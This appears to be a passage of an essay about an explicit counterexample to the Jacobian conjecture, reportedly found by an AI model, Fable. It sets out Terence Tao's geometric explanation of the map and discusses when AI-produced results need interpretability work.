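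The conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it magnifies a small region around a point. If it is never zero, different inputs close to one another always give different outputs. The conjecture said that in this case all inputs give different outputs, however far apart they are, so the map can be reversed. This is the counterexample, with u = 1 + xy:

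first output = u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

second output = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

third output = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can confirm by hand. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also reports a check of the map with a proof assistant, a program that verifies every logical step.

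The counterexample is short and refutes the conjecture with school algebra, but it doesn't show why it works. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog What's new, says that in this form it looks like a "massive miracle". The determinant could have had up to 1,329 nonconstant terms (the post gives 1,299, apparently a slip), and all of them cancel, even though three general polynomials of this size have only 360 adjustable coefficients in total.

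Other mathematicians had found a geometric explanation by then, and Tao rewrote it in more elementary terms. Multiplying a linear polynomial, L = as + bt, by a quadratic one, Q = cs² + dst + et², gives a cubic, which usually has three different linear factors. Any of the three could have been L, with the other two making up Q, so three pairs have the same product and the multiplication can't be reversed.

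If L and Q share no factor, a small change to the coefficients of their cubic product moves each factor only slightly, so it stays clear which of them belongs to L. Tao ensures that L and Q share no factor by setting a quantity called the resultant, which is zero exactly when they do share one, to 1. Fixing the resultant also rules out doubling L and halving Q to get the same product. Fixing one coefficient of the cubic then leaves three free numbers in L and Q together and three in the cubic, as the conjecture requires.

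The three inputs above now make sense. Their shared output stands for this cubic:

s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2)

Each input corresponds to choosing a different one of the three factors as L.

The argument also depends on a coincidence. The allowed pairs of L and Q form a curved three-dimensional set, which must be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space for the argument to work. It is, provided one fixes the right kind of coefficient. Tao verified this by calculation but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. Even a leading mathematician can therefore understand why most of a result holds and still have to rely on algebra for one step.

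Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complain that the AI gave no explanation with its answer. They explain which combinations of x, y and z appear in the counterexample, but call the coefficients an open problem. Tao's construction also produces the coefficients. Understanding the counterexample took considerable knowledge of polynomials and some help from AI. Tao discloses that he discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations.

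None of this required looking inside Fable. When a model can write a result in ordinary notation, and a proof or short calculation can settle whether it is true, people can get the result without extracting it from the network. The question of fidelity doesn't arise, because the result is not a claim about the network. Davies and colleagues needed attribution to find which knot measurements deserved attention, but a mathematician with the same question today might reasonably start by asking a language model.

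However, explaining the map doesn't explain how the model found it. Tao thought it highly unlikely that anyone could have found it by brute force. If Fable used a general method for choosing where to look, that method could be more valuable than the counterexample. To learn it, researchers would have to study the model's written reasoning or its activations.

Written answers replace less of the work outside mathematics. The X-ray networks produce only a score for each group, so they can't explain their predictions in words. A language model could usefully add untested cues to the list that began with body mass index and bone density, but somebody would still have to remove each cue from the images and see whether the networks' predictions changed.
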